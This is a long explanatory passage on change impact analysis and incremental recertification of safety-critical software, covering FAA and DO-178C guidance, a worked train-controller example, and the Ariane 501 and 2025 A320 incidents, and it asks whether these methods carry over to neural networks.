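# Change impact analysis and incremental recertification: from safety-critical software to neural networks

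## How a change to certified software is scoped

Change impact analysis is a procedure engineers follow when they modify software that people's safety depends on, such as the programs that control aircraft, cars, trains and medical devices. Before such software goes into service, its developer has to persuade a regulator or an independent assessor that it is acceptably safe, using a large body of test results, analyses and reviews. This evidence may no longer hold after a modification, so engineers work out which parts of the system the change can affect, repeat the checks on those parts, and keep the old results for the rest. Renewing approval on this basis is called incremental recertification.

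The motive is largely cost. In *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) reported on behalf of a group of British avionics companies that, for all but trivial changes, the cost of recertification depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes it approached or exceeded the cost of the first certification. The companies wanted the cost to depend on the change instead. But a developer who keeps an old result is making a claim about software that nobody has tested with the new part, and needs grounds for that claim.

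### Evidence, baselines and trace links

*Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) describes certification as a judgment based on claims, evidence and an argument. The claims name the harms to consider and the risk that society will tolerate, the evidence consists of the results of analyses, reviews and tests, and the argument leads from the evidence to the claims. For a train's brakes, a claim might be that the brakes engage within a second of a stop command, and the evidence might be 200 timed tests and a code inspection. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) defines safety evidence more broadly, as anything that adds confidence in safe operation and helps to show that a system meets a safety standard, including specifications and source code.

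Developers can't establish that a new version is safe enough by running it for a while and counting its failures, because the required failure rates are too low. Rushby calculates that 100 airliners of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10<sup>7</sup> flight hours. If ten systems have ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, and none of the hundred may be expected to occur in the life of the fleet, each condition can have a rate of at most about 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. For systems that depend heavily on software, Rushby puts the limit of accurate prediction or measurement at about 10<sup>-3</sup>. Developers therefore also need evidence about how they built the software and what is inside it, which is expensive to produce again after a change.

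How much of it they need depends on the assurance level, the degree of rigour a standard requires of software based on the harm a failure could do. From least to most strict, the levels are E to A in avionics, ASIL A to D in cars, and SIL 1 to 4 in railways.

Evidence always concerns a particular version of the software. Engineers therefore fix a baseline, an identified and approved version of the software and its evidence, and describe every change against it, because without one they could not list what had changed. NASA, the US space agency, defines a baseline as an agreed set of requirements, designs or documents whose changes go through formal approval and monitoring. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety-related electronics. The 61508 Association's guide for its assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), similarly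 describes a baseline as a stable revision that people can review and build on.

Trace links connect the items in the baseline. Suppose a requirement for a train reads "the doors shall stay locked above 5 km/h". One link connects this requirement to the part of the design that handles doors, another connects that part to the lines of code, and a third connects the requirement to the tests that check it. NASA has its projects link software requirements to hazards, design components and tests, and design components to code, though the exact set depends on the class of software. The links work in both directions, so an engineer who edits a line of code can trace it back to the requirement it implements, and from there to the tests.

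### From a change request to a list of tests

The usual definition of change impact analysis comes from the software engineer Shawn Bohner: "identifying the potential consequences of a change, or estimating what needs to be modified" (quoted in Borg, Alégroth and Runeson, 2017, *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis*). In the procedure for certified software that The 61508 Association describes, someone first files a request that gives the reason for the modification, its scope and the hazards it may affect. The impact analysis then identifies the software to change, the documents to update and the development phase to which the team must return, which is earlier for a changed requirement than for a coding error. After making the change, the team verifies the changed and affected modules, runs regression tests, and revalidates the complete system to the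 extent that the assurance level requires.

A company that makes industrial control systems, with over a million lines of code and SIL 2 certification, uses a form to scope each change. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) reproduces the form's twelve questions. Before committing any change to the code, a developer states, among other things, whether the problem is safety-critical, which code files the change modifies and at what SIL, which documents to revise, which test cases to run, and which requirements the test organisation must check again. The completed forms go into the safety case that the company presents to an external assessor. From interviews with 14 of the company's engineers, Borg and colleagues estimated that each engineer spends 50 to 100 hours a year on impact analysis.

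The analysis identifies the affected area, which is everything the engineers changed plus everything the change can reach through data, control, timing, memory or interfaces. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) advises developers to start from the released baseline and consider the requirements, design and code that a change affects as well as those it modifies.

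The next step is regression testing, which means rerunning existing tests to check that a change has not broken what worked before. The difficulty is choosing which tests to run. NASA's *SWE-191* handbook page describes several approaches. Engineers can find the smallest set of tests that executes every changed statement, run all tests that exercise a changed or affected component, or select every test on which the new program might give a different output from the old one. Under well-defined conditions, the last approach includes every existing test that would reveal a fault. The first requires the least testing but gives the least protection to parts that nobody edited. In its guidance for medical device makers, *General Principles of Software Validation*, the US Food and Drug Administration asks for regression tests to show that these "unchanged but vulnerable portions of the system" have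 not been harmed.

### Four premises for keeping old evidence

To go from "the change does not reach this part" to "the old result for this part stands" is an inference, and standards seldom spell it out. Rushby remarks that where developers certify by following prescribed methods, the claims and the argument stay largely implicit. Written down, the argument for keeping old evidence needs four premises:

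1. Effects travel only along dependencies.
2. The dependencies are on record, or engineers can recover them.
3. Each piece of evidence concerns an identified part or requirement.
4. A part that the change does not reach behaves as before, so its evidence stands.

Software does not automatically satisfy the first premise. In Rushby's example, a sender program and a receiver program share a processor and are meant to interact only through messages. Without adequate isolation, a malfunctioning receiver can write into the sender's memory, or occupy the processor so that the sender never runs. A diagram of the messages would not show either problem. Engineers prevent such interference by partitioning, which covers any design measure that stops one component from disturbing another's memory, timing or data. Rushby gives weak isolation as one reason why safety arguments about separate components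 did not amount to a safety argument about the whole system. In 2007 the FAA certified only complete aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and did not certify software separately.

Trace links are one way to record dependencies. Fenn and colleagues developed a more exact one, in which each software element has a list of guarantees and of the dependencies behind them. A speed estimator might guarantee a speed correct to within 1 km/h, provided that it receives a fresh sensor reading every 50 milliseconds. If another element guarantees those readings, engineers can link the two statements, and they can build chains of such links across the system. The chains are only as complete as the list of dependencies. Fenn and colleagues compiled that list by hand in their trial, and they thought that higher-risk systems would need a more formal method. Ordinary records are less tidy. One senior developer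 told Borg and colleagues that finding the tests a change affects indirectly is "quite difficult", and in the 2017 paper from the same interviews they reported that some engineers did not consider trace links particularly useful.

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes making the third premise true by keeping records. Each piece of evidence gets a list of the inputs used to produce it, with their version numbers. If the current version of an input is newer than the one listed, a tool flags the evidence as out of date. With further records, the tool could also follow indirect inputs, for example from a component's life test to an analysis that used the test, and then to a second analysis that used the first. The proposal is sensible, although Jaradat and Graydon had not yet implemented it when they published. Their example,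 a fuel gauge for heavy vehicles, also exposes a limit. The gauge's software consists of five concurrent tasks, and the evidence is a proof that the tasks together never get stuck. Because the proof depends on how all five tasks work together, removing one and moving its work to another puts the whole proof in question, even if the other three have little to do with the change.

In ordinary software, the fourth premise rests on the fact that the same code, starting from the same state and receiving the same inputs on the same processor, produces the same outputs. An unaffected part therefore repeats its old behaviour, including its old faults. The conditions for this are strict, and a new processor or configuration setting can violate them even if the code is unchanged.

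### A worked example

For example, a train controller might have five components. A sensor filter (A) smooths the readings from the wheels, and a speed estimator (B) calculates a speed from the smoothed readings. Brake logic (C) and door logic (D) both use that speed, and an event log (E) records what C and D do. Each component has four tests, for a total of 20.

An engineer now changes one number in the door logic D, the speed below which the doors may open. D sends data only to E, so the affected area is D and E, and the engineer repeats 8 of the 20 tests. The other 12 results remain valid because A, B and C receive nothing from D, so their behavior does not change.

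Next the engineer makes an equally small edit, changing the number of readings that filter A averages. The smoothed reading feeds the speed, the speed feeds the brakes and the doors, and both feed the log. The change therefore affects the entire controller, and the engineer repeats all 20 tests.

| Changed component | Affected area | Tests to repeat | Old results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sensor filter | A, B, C, D, E | 20 | 0 |
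| B, speed estimator | B, C, D, E | 16 | 4 |
| C, brake logic | C, E | 8 | 12 |
| D, door logic | D, E | 8 | 12 |
| E, event log | E | 4 | 16 |

In general, let R(X) be the set containing component X and every component reachable from X by following the arrows. A change to X requires 4 × |R(X)| tests, where |R(X)| is the number of components in that set. The scope therefore depends on where the change is made, not on how many lines are edited. If changes were spread evenly over the five components, the average would be 11.2 tests, a little over half of the full set. A team that mostly changes the log would run far fewer, while a team that keeps adjusting the filter would run the full set each time. This is why Fenn and colleagues first predict the changes a system is likely to undergo, then draw its module boundaries to contain them.

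Some rules do consider the size of a change, but for a different purpose. NASA's *Appendix A. Definitions* gives a rough scale, based on common usage, for classifying reused software. The software still counts as off-the-shelf if less than 5 percent of its code changes, as modified if less than 30 percent changes, and as a new development above that. The one-number change to the filter would fall far below 5 percent and would still require every test.

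Small changes to the example show how much the result depends on the first two premises. Suppose D shares memory with C and nothing prevents D from overwriting it. A change to D can then affect C as well, so 12 tests must be repeated, although the data-flow diagram still yields 8. Or suppose the records omit the link from B to D. After a change to the speed estimator B, the engineer repeats 12 tests instead of the required 16, and the four old results for the doors D go into the new safety file without being marked as stale. A loop is a bigger problem for the budget than for safety. If the log E sent a "memory full" signal back to the filter A, every component would be downstream of every other, and any change would require all 20 tests to be repeated.

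Following the arrows gives an outer limit, which engineers can sometimes tighten. If they show that the modified filter still meets all its guarantees to the speed estimator, they can argue for stopping at A. Fenn and colleagues aimed for this kind of saving, but their process was still under development in 2007.

NASA has its engineers repeat the safety tests for safety-critical code, and for any software on the same platform as such code, even after minor changes and whatever the impact analysis concluded. If one of the four tests of each component were a safety test, a change to the door logic would require 11 tests instead of 8. The three extra tests guard against a dependency that nobody recorded, and would be unnecessary only if the premises were certain to hold.

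### The same question for a neural network

A neural network is a different kind of program. It turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as "signal at red", through successive layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called weights, adds the products and passes the result on. A network can have from a few hundred to many billions of weights. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets them by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a collection of examples. To change what the network does, developers either retrain it from scratch or fine-tune it, which means training it further from its existing weights. Both methods can alter every weight at once while the code that performs the arithmetic stays the same. It is unclear what a trace link would connect a single weight to, which part of the network a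 passed test covers, or whether a change to the weights leaves any part unaffected. The question is whether the four premises hold for neural networks and, if they do not, what else could justify keeping the old evidence.

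## Aircraft software under DO-178C

Developers of aircraft software typically obtain approval by following DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, a US standards organisation, issued it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the equivalent ED-12C a month later. DO-178C sets objectives for planning, developing and verifying software, and describes activities that meet them and the evidence a developer should be able to produce. Higher assurance levels have more objectives. Under DO-178B, the 1992 version, even Level D software, which could contribute to no more than a minor failure of the aircraft, had 28 objectives.

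Regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C as one way to comply with their rules but do not require it. They set out their terms in two closely matched documents, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), usually cited as AC 20-115D, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D* (2017). Both contain a procedure for modifying or reusing software approved under an older version of the standard, and both refer to section 12.1 of DO-178C for the modifications themselves.

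### Reusing an approved program

Section 12.1 is about previously developed software. It covers modifying a program, installing it on a different aircraft, moving it to different hardware or development tools, and upgrading evidence that is not strict enough for a new use.

When developers modify software, they perform an impact analysis and verify the affected area again. A new installation can also undermine earlier evidence, even if the code is unchanged. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), an order to the agency's certification staff, gives the example of an air data computer that works in piston-engined aircraft below 14,500 feet and is then installed in a corporate jet that flies at 50,000 feet. The computer calculates altitude and airspeed from outside air measurements, and the jet will expose it to pressures that the earlier tests may not have included. When the use differed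 this much, the FAA expected the developer to assure the software against the current standard.

The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) explains to the agency's engineers that DO-178C contains more detail than DO-178B on new hardware and tools. A different code generator, or the same one with different options, may produce different code from the same design, so the developer has to analyse the effect. After a change of processor, the developer identifies which components need modification and which hardware and software integration tests to run again. The developer always has to rerun some minimum set of those tests.

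Software has to be upgraded when it needs a higher assurance level than the one it was developed for. Levels are harder to compare for old programs because the 1982 and 1985 versions of the standard had three levels rather than five, but AC 20-115D contains a conversion table. Software developed to Level 2 of DO-178A is acceptable at Levels B, C and D, but a developer who needs Level A has to upgrade the whole baseline, including the development processes. In 2003 the FAA had called for further analysis before accepting Level 2 software at Level B.

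Under the FAA procedure in AC 20-115D, the developer first checks the program's history for safety-related difficulties in service, mandatory corrective orders from the regulator and unresolved problem reports, and plans how to resolve them. The developer then checks the assurance level. If the history and assurance level are satisfactory and the program needs no modification, the original approval may stand. If it does need modification, the developer carries out a change impact analysis, does the verification that the analysis shows is needed, and summarises the results for the regulator.

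Developers can also choose which version of the standard to apply to a modification. They may keep working to the older version if they have maintained the original plans, processes and tools and can still use them, but they may not then describe the result as equivalent to DO-178C. Alternatively, they can bring their processes up to DO-178C and make the change under section 12.1, after which they may declare the whole program equivalent, including the parts they did not modify. Support for the unmodified code, which was written and checked under an earlier standard, comes from its original approval, its service record and an impact analysis showing that the change does not affect it.

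### The ten analyses

DO-178C has to be bought from RTCA, and AC 20-115D only refers readers to the analyses listed in DO-178C. The fullest public account of an impact analysis is in chapters 10 and 11 of an older document, FAA Order 8110.49 (2003), which the agency wrote for DO-178B. Chapter 11 lists ten analyses for a developer to perform where they apply.

Suppose a flight computer's altitude alert warns the crew when the aircraft drifts from its chosen altitude. The alert averages the last 8 altitude readings, and an engineer raises this to 16 to prevent false alarms.

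The engineer starts with traceability analysis, following the links from the changed code to requirements, design and tests. In this case, the links might lead to a requirement on how soon the alert must sound and to the tests that time it. The engineer picks the tests to repeat, writes new ones if the old testing was deficient, and decides whether to run them on a single module, in flight, or at some level in between. The commentary *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) notes that DO-178C has since strengthened traceability by making trace data a distinct item of evidence, with links that must work in both directions.

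The engineer next analyzes the memory margin and timing margin. The alert now stores eight more readings and takes slightly longer to add them up, so the engineer confirms that the computer still has enough spare memory and processor time, and that no other task misses its deadline. The trace links would not show either effect. For example, a display function that exchanges no data with the alert could still run late because the alert occupies the processor for longer.

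Data flow analysis identifies the components that receive the new average. If both the alert and the autopilot use it, the change affects the autopilot too. Control flow analysis examines which components activate which others, and in what order. Input/output analysis covers traffic to and from the computer, including the load on its data buses and its access to hardware devices.

The seventh analysis covers the development environment, because a new compiler version or a different optimisation setting can change the program that runs on the aircraft even if the source code stays the same. The eighth covers operational characteristics, such as gains, filters, limits and fault handling, and is the most important one for the altitude alert. At ten readings a second, an average of 8 readings lags behind a steadily changing altitude by 0.35 seconds, and an average of 16 lags by 0.75 seconds.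 The edit suppresses false alarms but also delays genuine ones, so the engineer has to show that the delay is acceptable.

The last two analyses cover maintenance and partitioning. Some aircraft certificates depend on periodic maintenance tasks, and the engineer checks whether the change requires new or different ones. For partitioning, the engineer confirms that the change leaves the design's protective mechanisms intact.

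Most of these analyses support the premise that a change has effects only through known dependencies, since they trace possible effects through data, control, memory, timing and hardware. The environment analysis supports the separate premise that unaffected code behaves as before. The FAA added that the list was not exhaustive and that the depth of the work should vary with the complexity, criticality and extent of the change.

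### Changed, affected and unaffected parts

Chapter 10 of the FAA order defines the unaffected portion of a program as the parts that the developer did not modify and that the change does not reach. Developers identify it by analysing control flow, data flow, memory use and timing. This portion already has an approval basis, so the regulator could accept it without a new assessment. The right to keep old evidence therefore depends on the quality of those four analyses.

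When a developer modifies an older program and installs it on a different aircraft under DO-178B, the order also distinguishes edited components from those the edit only affects. Edited components must meet all the objectives for their level, including structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise. For affected components whose code is unchanged, the developer may not have to repeat the internal coverage work. The developer must still test the affected functions against their requirements and show that the tests exercise the connections between components, which engineers call data coupling and control coupling.

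Applied to the train controller of the earlier example, a change to the speed estimator B would lead to the following work.

| Component | Status | Work after the change |
|---|---|---|
| B, speed estimator | Changed | Tests against requirements, structural coverage, coupling coverage |
| C, brake logic; D, door logic; E, event log | Unchanged but affected | Tests of affected functions, coupling coverage |
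| A, sensor filter | Unaffected | None, if the analyses are right |

The FAA pointed to service experience as a further mitigation for errors that may remain undetected in the unaffected portion. This is weak support for the most critical software, because its tolerable failure rates, as Rushby's figures show, are too low to confirm from operating hours.

Chapter 11 also gives figures at which a change could have an adverse effect on safety:

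- less than 5 percent of memory remains spare;
- less than 10 percent of processing time remains spare, or the timing margin is unpredictable;
- less than 5 percent of input/output capacity, such as bus capacity, remains spare;
- the developer has to redo more than half of the coverage analysis for data and control coupling.

The FAA offered these figures as examples and did not derive them. The first three apply to the state of the computer after the change, so whether an update crosses them also depends on earlier updates. Suppose the flight computer repeats its work every 100 milliseconds and the longer average adds 3 milliseconds. If the computer was previously busy for at most 80 milliseconds of each cycle, 17 percent of the time remains spare and the change raises no warning. If earlier updates had already raised that load to 88 milliseconds, the same change leaves 9 percent, which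 is below the threshold. A developer who compared each update only with the previous one could use up the margin through a series of small changes.

The coupling figure measures how much old evidence the change has invalidated, while NASA's percentages for classifying reused software count edited code. Edited code is easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of how much of the evidence is still valid.

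### Minor and major changes

The impact analysis also determines how closely the regulator examines a change. Under the US regulation 14 CFR 21.93, a change to an aircraft's approved design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major.

The FAA order gives four examples of software changes that might be minor: reformatting maintenance information, adding an output interface, selecting different data from options the developer has already verified, and changing a gain to a value "within a band of gain settings originally tested and approved". A gain is a number that sets how strongly a control system reacts, such as how far an autopilot moves a control surface for each degree of heading error.

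In the gain example, engineers can keep old evidence for a different reason. The new gain changes the aircraft's behaviour and may affect every component downstream, but the old tests already covered the new value, or values on either side of it. Those tests remain useful only if the system behaves predictably between the tested values and the other settings match those used in the tests.

In the same chapter, the FAA required developers to base the classification of a change on the impact analysis, not on "metrics or a count of lines of code". A change is not minor if the regulator cannot readily establish that the developer made it correctly under the original approval. Developers also may not use the simpler route for a system that has had difficulties in service or that now has a different use.

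The developer documents and verifies a minor change without further FAA oversight, but still sends the agency a description and a justification. The developer can also propose a standing procedure for classifying changes. The FAA then approves the procedure and periodically reviews its use, and the developer notifies the agency of each proposed change and its classification. Equipment with a change that the developer considers minor should not be installed on an aircraft in service until the FAA, or an engineer authorised to act for it, has agreed with the classification.

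For a major change, the FAA or its authorised engineer reviews the developer's plan or a summary of the impact analysis, and how the developer proposes to address the issues it raises. After the work, they check that the final documents record the results and identify which evidence is new, modified or reused.

The company that performs the analysis has a conflict of interest, because it saves time and money if the result is "minor". To address this, the order has the regulator approve the classification method and agree with each result. This protects against a dishonest or careless classification more than against an honest analysis that misses a dependency.

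The changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which regulations an aircraft must meet after a major change. By default, these are the regulations in force when the company applies for the change. The rule allows earlier regulations if the change is not significant. A change is significant if, for example, the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Even for a significant change, the rule allows earlier regulations for areas that the change does not affect, and for affected areas where meeting the newer ones would be impractical or would add little to safety. This applies the reasoning of impact analysis to regulations instead of test results. A substantial change requires a new type certificate, the approval that covers a whole aircraft design.

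The rule became controversial after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had approved as a change to an older design. In 2020, Congress ordered the agency to re-examine the assumptions behind such approvals.

A cybersecurity report by the AIA (2022), the trade association of US aerospace manufacturers, describes a four-level scale of changes: minor, major but not significant, major and significant, and major and substantial. Its preferred method is to list the direct changes, then add the unchanged areas that they may affect. The association also found that the security guidance, DO-326A, did not fit the established impact analyses for systems, software and electronic hardware. A developer could therefore have a well-tested method for tracing safety effects and a separate, less settled one for security effects.

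### The withdrawal of the detailed guidance

Order 8110.49 no longer contains this material. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) replaced it on 29 March 2018 and left out chapters 5 to 16. The FAA said this was to eliminate duplication or conflict, since two newer circulars covered the topics or the agency had removed them. It did not report any technical fault in the ten analyses.

The two FAA circulars are AC 20-115D and AC 00-69, which supplements it with a short list of best practices. According to the FAA, a change impact analysis should summarise the changes and their impact, describe the problem reports that the developer intends to correct, and list any new functions. It should also address changes to the software level, the development processes and tools, the processor and other hardware, the interfaces, and the configuration data, "especially when activating or deactivating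 functions". For each item, the developer describes the impact and identifies the activities needed to keep the software safe and compliant. EASA attached an almost identical list to its own document.

AC 00-69 leaves out the numerical margins, the definition of the unaffected portion, the examples of minor changes and the warning against counting lines of code. It also no longer lists memory, timing and partitioning as separate analyses, though a developer may still need them to describe the impact properly. Its status is weaker too, because the FAA presents it as complementary information rather than guidance, and developers "may consider" using it. AC 20-115D is firmer and instructs the developer to perform one or more of the analyses identified in section 12.1 of DO-178C.

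The older text still explains better what an impact analysis involves, but a developer can't cite its figures as current FAA policy. The withdrawal leaves more to the judgment of the developer and the individual certification engineer, which may suit experienced companies but gives outsiders less to check them against.

### Keeping a change inside a boundary

Developers can design a system so that later changes affect less of it. This matters most in integrated modular avionics, where functions that once had their own computers share processors, memory and data buses. Engineers must therefore partition these systems by giving each program its own region of memory and share of processor time.

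Suppose the altitude alert has a reserved slot of 20 milliseconds in every 100, and the new version needs 15 milliseconds instead of 12. The alert still fits, so the other programs run exactly when they did before and their timing evidence remains valid. Without reserved slots, the engineer would have to recalculate the timing of every program on the processor.

The old evidence then depends on the partitioning, which has to be as trustworthy as the most critical software it protects. The 2003 FAA order requires the developer to verify the protection between programs of different levels to the highest level in the system. It also gives the example of a navigation system that runs on an existing operating system. Losing navigation might be only a minor failure, while misleading navigation is usually a major one. If the developer can show that any failure of the operating system leads to loss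 of navigation and never to a false position, the operating system needs to meet only Level D. The developer also has to rule out a common fault that disables several identical functions at once.

However, analysis alone may not be adequate protection. For Level A and B software, the FAA's best-practice circular recommends considering protection mechanisms that work while the program runs. The circular's list of foreseeable errors includes corrupted memory and timing problems caused by a lack of partitioning. Such a mechanism can contain an interaction that the impact analysis missed.

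RTCA's DO-297, from 2005, builds an approval process on this kind of architecture. A regulator can accept a shared computing module, then an application that runs on it, then the integrated system, before anyone installs it on an aircraft. Each step of this incremental acceptance gives credit that later steps can use. DO-297 treats changing a module or application and reusing one as separate tasks with their own evidence. A supplier who changes one application can keep the credit for the module and the other applications, as long as the changed application stays within the limits on which that credit depends. The installer still has to show that the accepted parts work together in the particular aircraft.

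The FAA has a similar arrangement for individual software components. Its circular on reusable components, AC 20-148, covers a component's first acceptance, its later use in other projects, and changes to it.

Chapter 12 of the 2003 FAA order lists the conditions under which evidence from one project could be reused in another. The evidence had to be unchanged, and the new project could not require a higher assurance level. The component had to receive inputs of an equivalent type and range, run on the same target computer, and serve the same operational purpose. The developer also had to conduct equivalent integration and system tests and check that no open problem report affected the component. These conditions make explicit the assumption that an unaffected component behaves as before. The input range condition is easy to overlook, because a component can receive values outside its tested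 range even if its code has not changed.

### Changes that need no new approval

An airline can change user-modifiable software without asking the regulator again, within limits that the developer and the regulator agree on before the first certification. The regulator also approves the modification procedures and protective mechanisms as part of the system.

The FAA set strict conditions for this freedom in 2003. An airline's modification should not affect safety margins, the aircraft's operational capabilities, the crew's workload or the rest of the software. The protection for the rest of the software had to withstand accidents and deliberate interference, and it could not depend on the airline doing anything correctly. Any software that provided this protection needed the highest assurance level in the system. The airline became responsible for verifying its changes and recording versions.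 If a change went outside a pre-approved range of data or parameters, the software lost its user-modifiable status and needed design approval.

Approval did not cover the information an airline chose to display on the flight deck. The display also had to mark data from user-modifiable software as advisory, unless that status was already obvious or another authority had approved the information.

Trims are adjustable values that tune how equipment behaves. Under the order, when software had several trims that might affect safety, the FAA generally did not accept testing each one separately across its range, because values that were acceptable alone might be unacceptable in combination. Developers can rarely test every combination, so the FAA would normally accept only specific sets of trim values that the developer had verified together.

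For example, one autopilot trim might set how strongly the aircraft responds to an error, and another how many readings the autopilot averages before responding. The autopilot can work well with a strong response and a short average, or with a gentle response and a long average. But if a strong response is combined with a long average, the autopilot is responding to out-of-date readings and can overcorrect repeatedly, making the aircraft oscillate. Tests that varied one trim and left the other at its normal value would not reveal this.

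Five trims with 20 settings each require 100 tests if engineers vary one trim at a time, but testing every combination requires 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million, which would take about six years at one test a minute. Engineers can run fewer tests if they have evidence that two trims do not interact or that the worst behaviour occurs at the ends of the range. Similarly, two gains may each lie within their own tested band and still form a pair that nobody has tested.

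DO-178C introduced related provisions for parameter data items, which are sets of values, such as configuration tables or databases, that influence a program's behavior but are stored in a file separate from its executable code. The commentary *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* explains that regulators had previously handled such files through special conditions for individual projects, particularly in integrated modular avionics. Under the new provisions, a developer can change and verify the file without verifying the code again.

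To justify this separation, the developer first writes requirements for the file's structure, the attributes of its elements and, where applicable, their values. The developer must then show that the code handles values within the stated limits and responds safely to a file whose structure or attributes are invalid. For each new file, the developer checks that it has the right structure, contains nothing unintended, and holds values that are correct and consistent with one another, not just within range.

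Suppose a file lists the maximum speed for each of six flap positions, and the requirements allow speeds from 100 to 250 knots, decreasing as the flaps extend. The developer tests the code with files at and within those limits, and with damaged files. When an airline later orders an aircraft with slightly different flaps, the developer supplies six new speeds and verifies the new file. The earlier tests of the code remain valid because they covered the range of tables the requirements permit. If the new flaps had a seventh position, the file would no longer fit the approved structure, and the developer would have to reexamine the code.

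The FAA therefore has its engineers confirm that developers can recognise when a new file requires them to verify the code again or modify it. The method depends on developers specifying what makes a file valid and showing that the code is safe with every valid file. This is practical for a file containing six speeds in descending order. A neural network's weights are also stored separately from the code that uses them, but it is harder to say whether they can count as parameter data, because nobody can specify the correct value of each weight in advance.

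## Two incidents after software was reused or updated

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up because engineers had reused software from Ariane 4 without checking it against the new rocket's flight path. In 2025 Airbus provisionally linked an aircraft's sudden drop in flight to a software update, and airlines had to reinstall an earlier version on thousands of aircraft.

### Ariane 501

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. The system sends the results to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two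 of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design, and especially their software, was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

Before lift-off, the unit must determine which way is down and which way is north while the rocket stands still. On Ariane 4, this alignment function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The function therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of Ariane 5's flight, when its results were meaningless.

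One of those results was the horizontal bias, a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Converting a value outside that range causes an error. On Ariane 4, the bias stayed within the range while the alignment function ran. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and its bias passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off, some ten seconds before the alignment function would have stopped.

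The standby unit failed first and shut down its processor, as its specification required after any error of this kind. The active unit, running the same code and measuring the same motion, failed about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters separated, and the self-destruct system fired. A second unit protects against a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably still working, but not against a design error that both units share.

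The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could overflow, and they had protected four of them. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose trajectory could not produce a value large enough to overflow. But the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

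That decision also affected testing. Since the specification did not mention the new trajectory, nobody tested the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight. The Inquiry Board concluded that such a test was feasible, using artificial accelerometer signals and a turntable, and would have exposed the fault. Simulations of the complete flight control system were another chance to find it. The original plan was to connect the real units, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this, including the difficulty of generating precise enough test signals. It still saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier qualification, or use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for the new rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the real trajectory data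 and reproduced the failure.

The fourth premise for keeping old evidence, that an unaffected part behaves as before, failed here. The code was unchanged and would have produced the same outputs as on Ariane 4 if given the same inputs, but it received different ones. An impact analysis that started from edited lines of code would have found nothing to retest in the alignment function. To find the problem, engineers would have had to trace the new trajectory's effect on the horizontal velocity, and from there on the horizontal bias and its conversion. They could have worked out that dependency, but the specification did not record it, so the second premise was weak as well. The FAA's example of an air data computer moved to a higher-flying jet involves the same kind of mismatch.

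Ariane 4's good record could not have revealed the fault, however many times the rocket flew, because the variable never came near the limit.

The Inquiry Board presumed that the engineers had kept the alignment function because it seemed unwise to change software that worked well. Incremental recertification encourages the same habit, because existing evidence still counts for unedited code, while removing even a useless function requires new verification work. Removing the alignment function would have prevented the accident. The board recommended switching off the function after lift-off and, more generally, running no software in flight that the flight does not need.

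The inquiry board also recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values it receives, and check these assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It thought every mission-critical device should be required to have a statement of such restrictions. This is close to the method of Fenn and colleagues, which states each guarantee together with the conditions it depends on. A guarantee that the unit would supply correct attitude data "provided that the horizontal bias stays below 32,768" would have given the Ariane 5 team a specific condition to check.

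### The A320 update

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose pitched down without a command from the pilots. According to a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is leading the investigation, the air was smooth and the aircraft lost about 100 feet (reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports, 2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), adds that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it and probably occurred during a switchover between flight-control computers.

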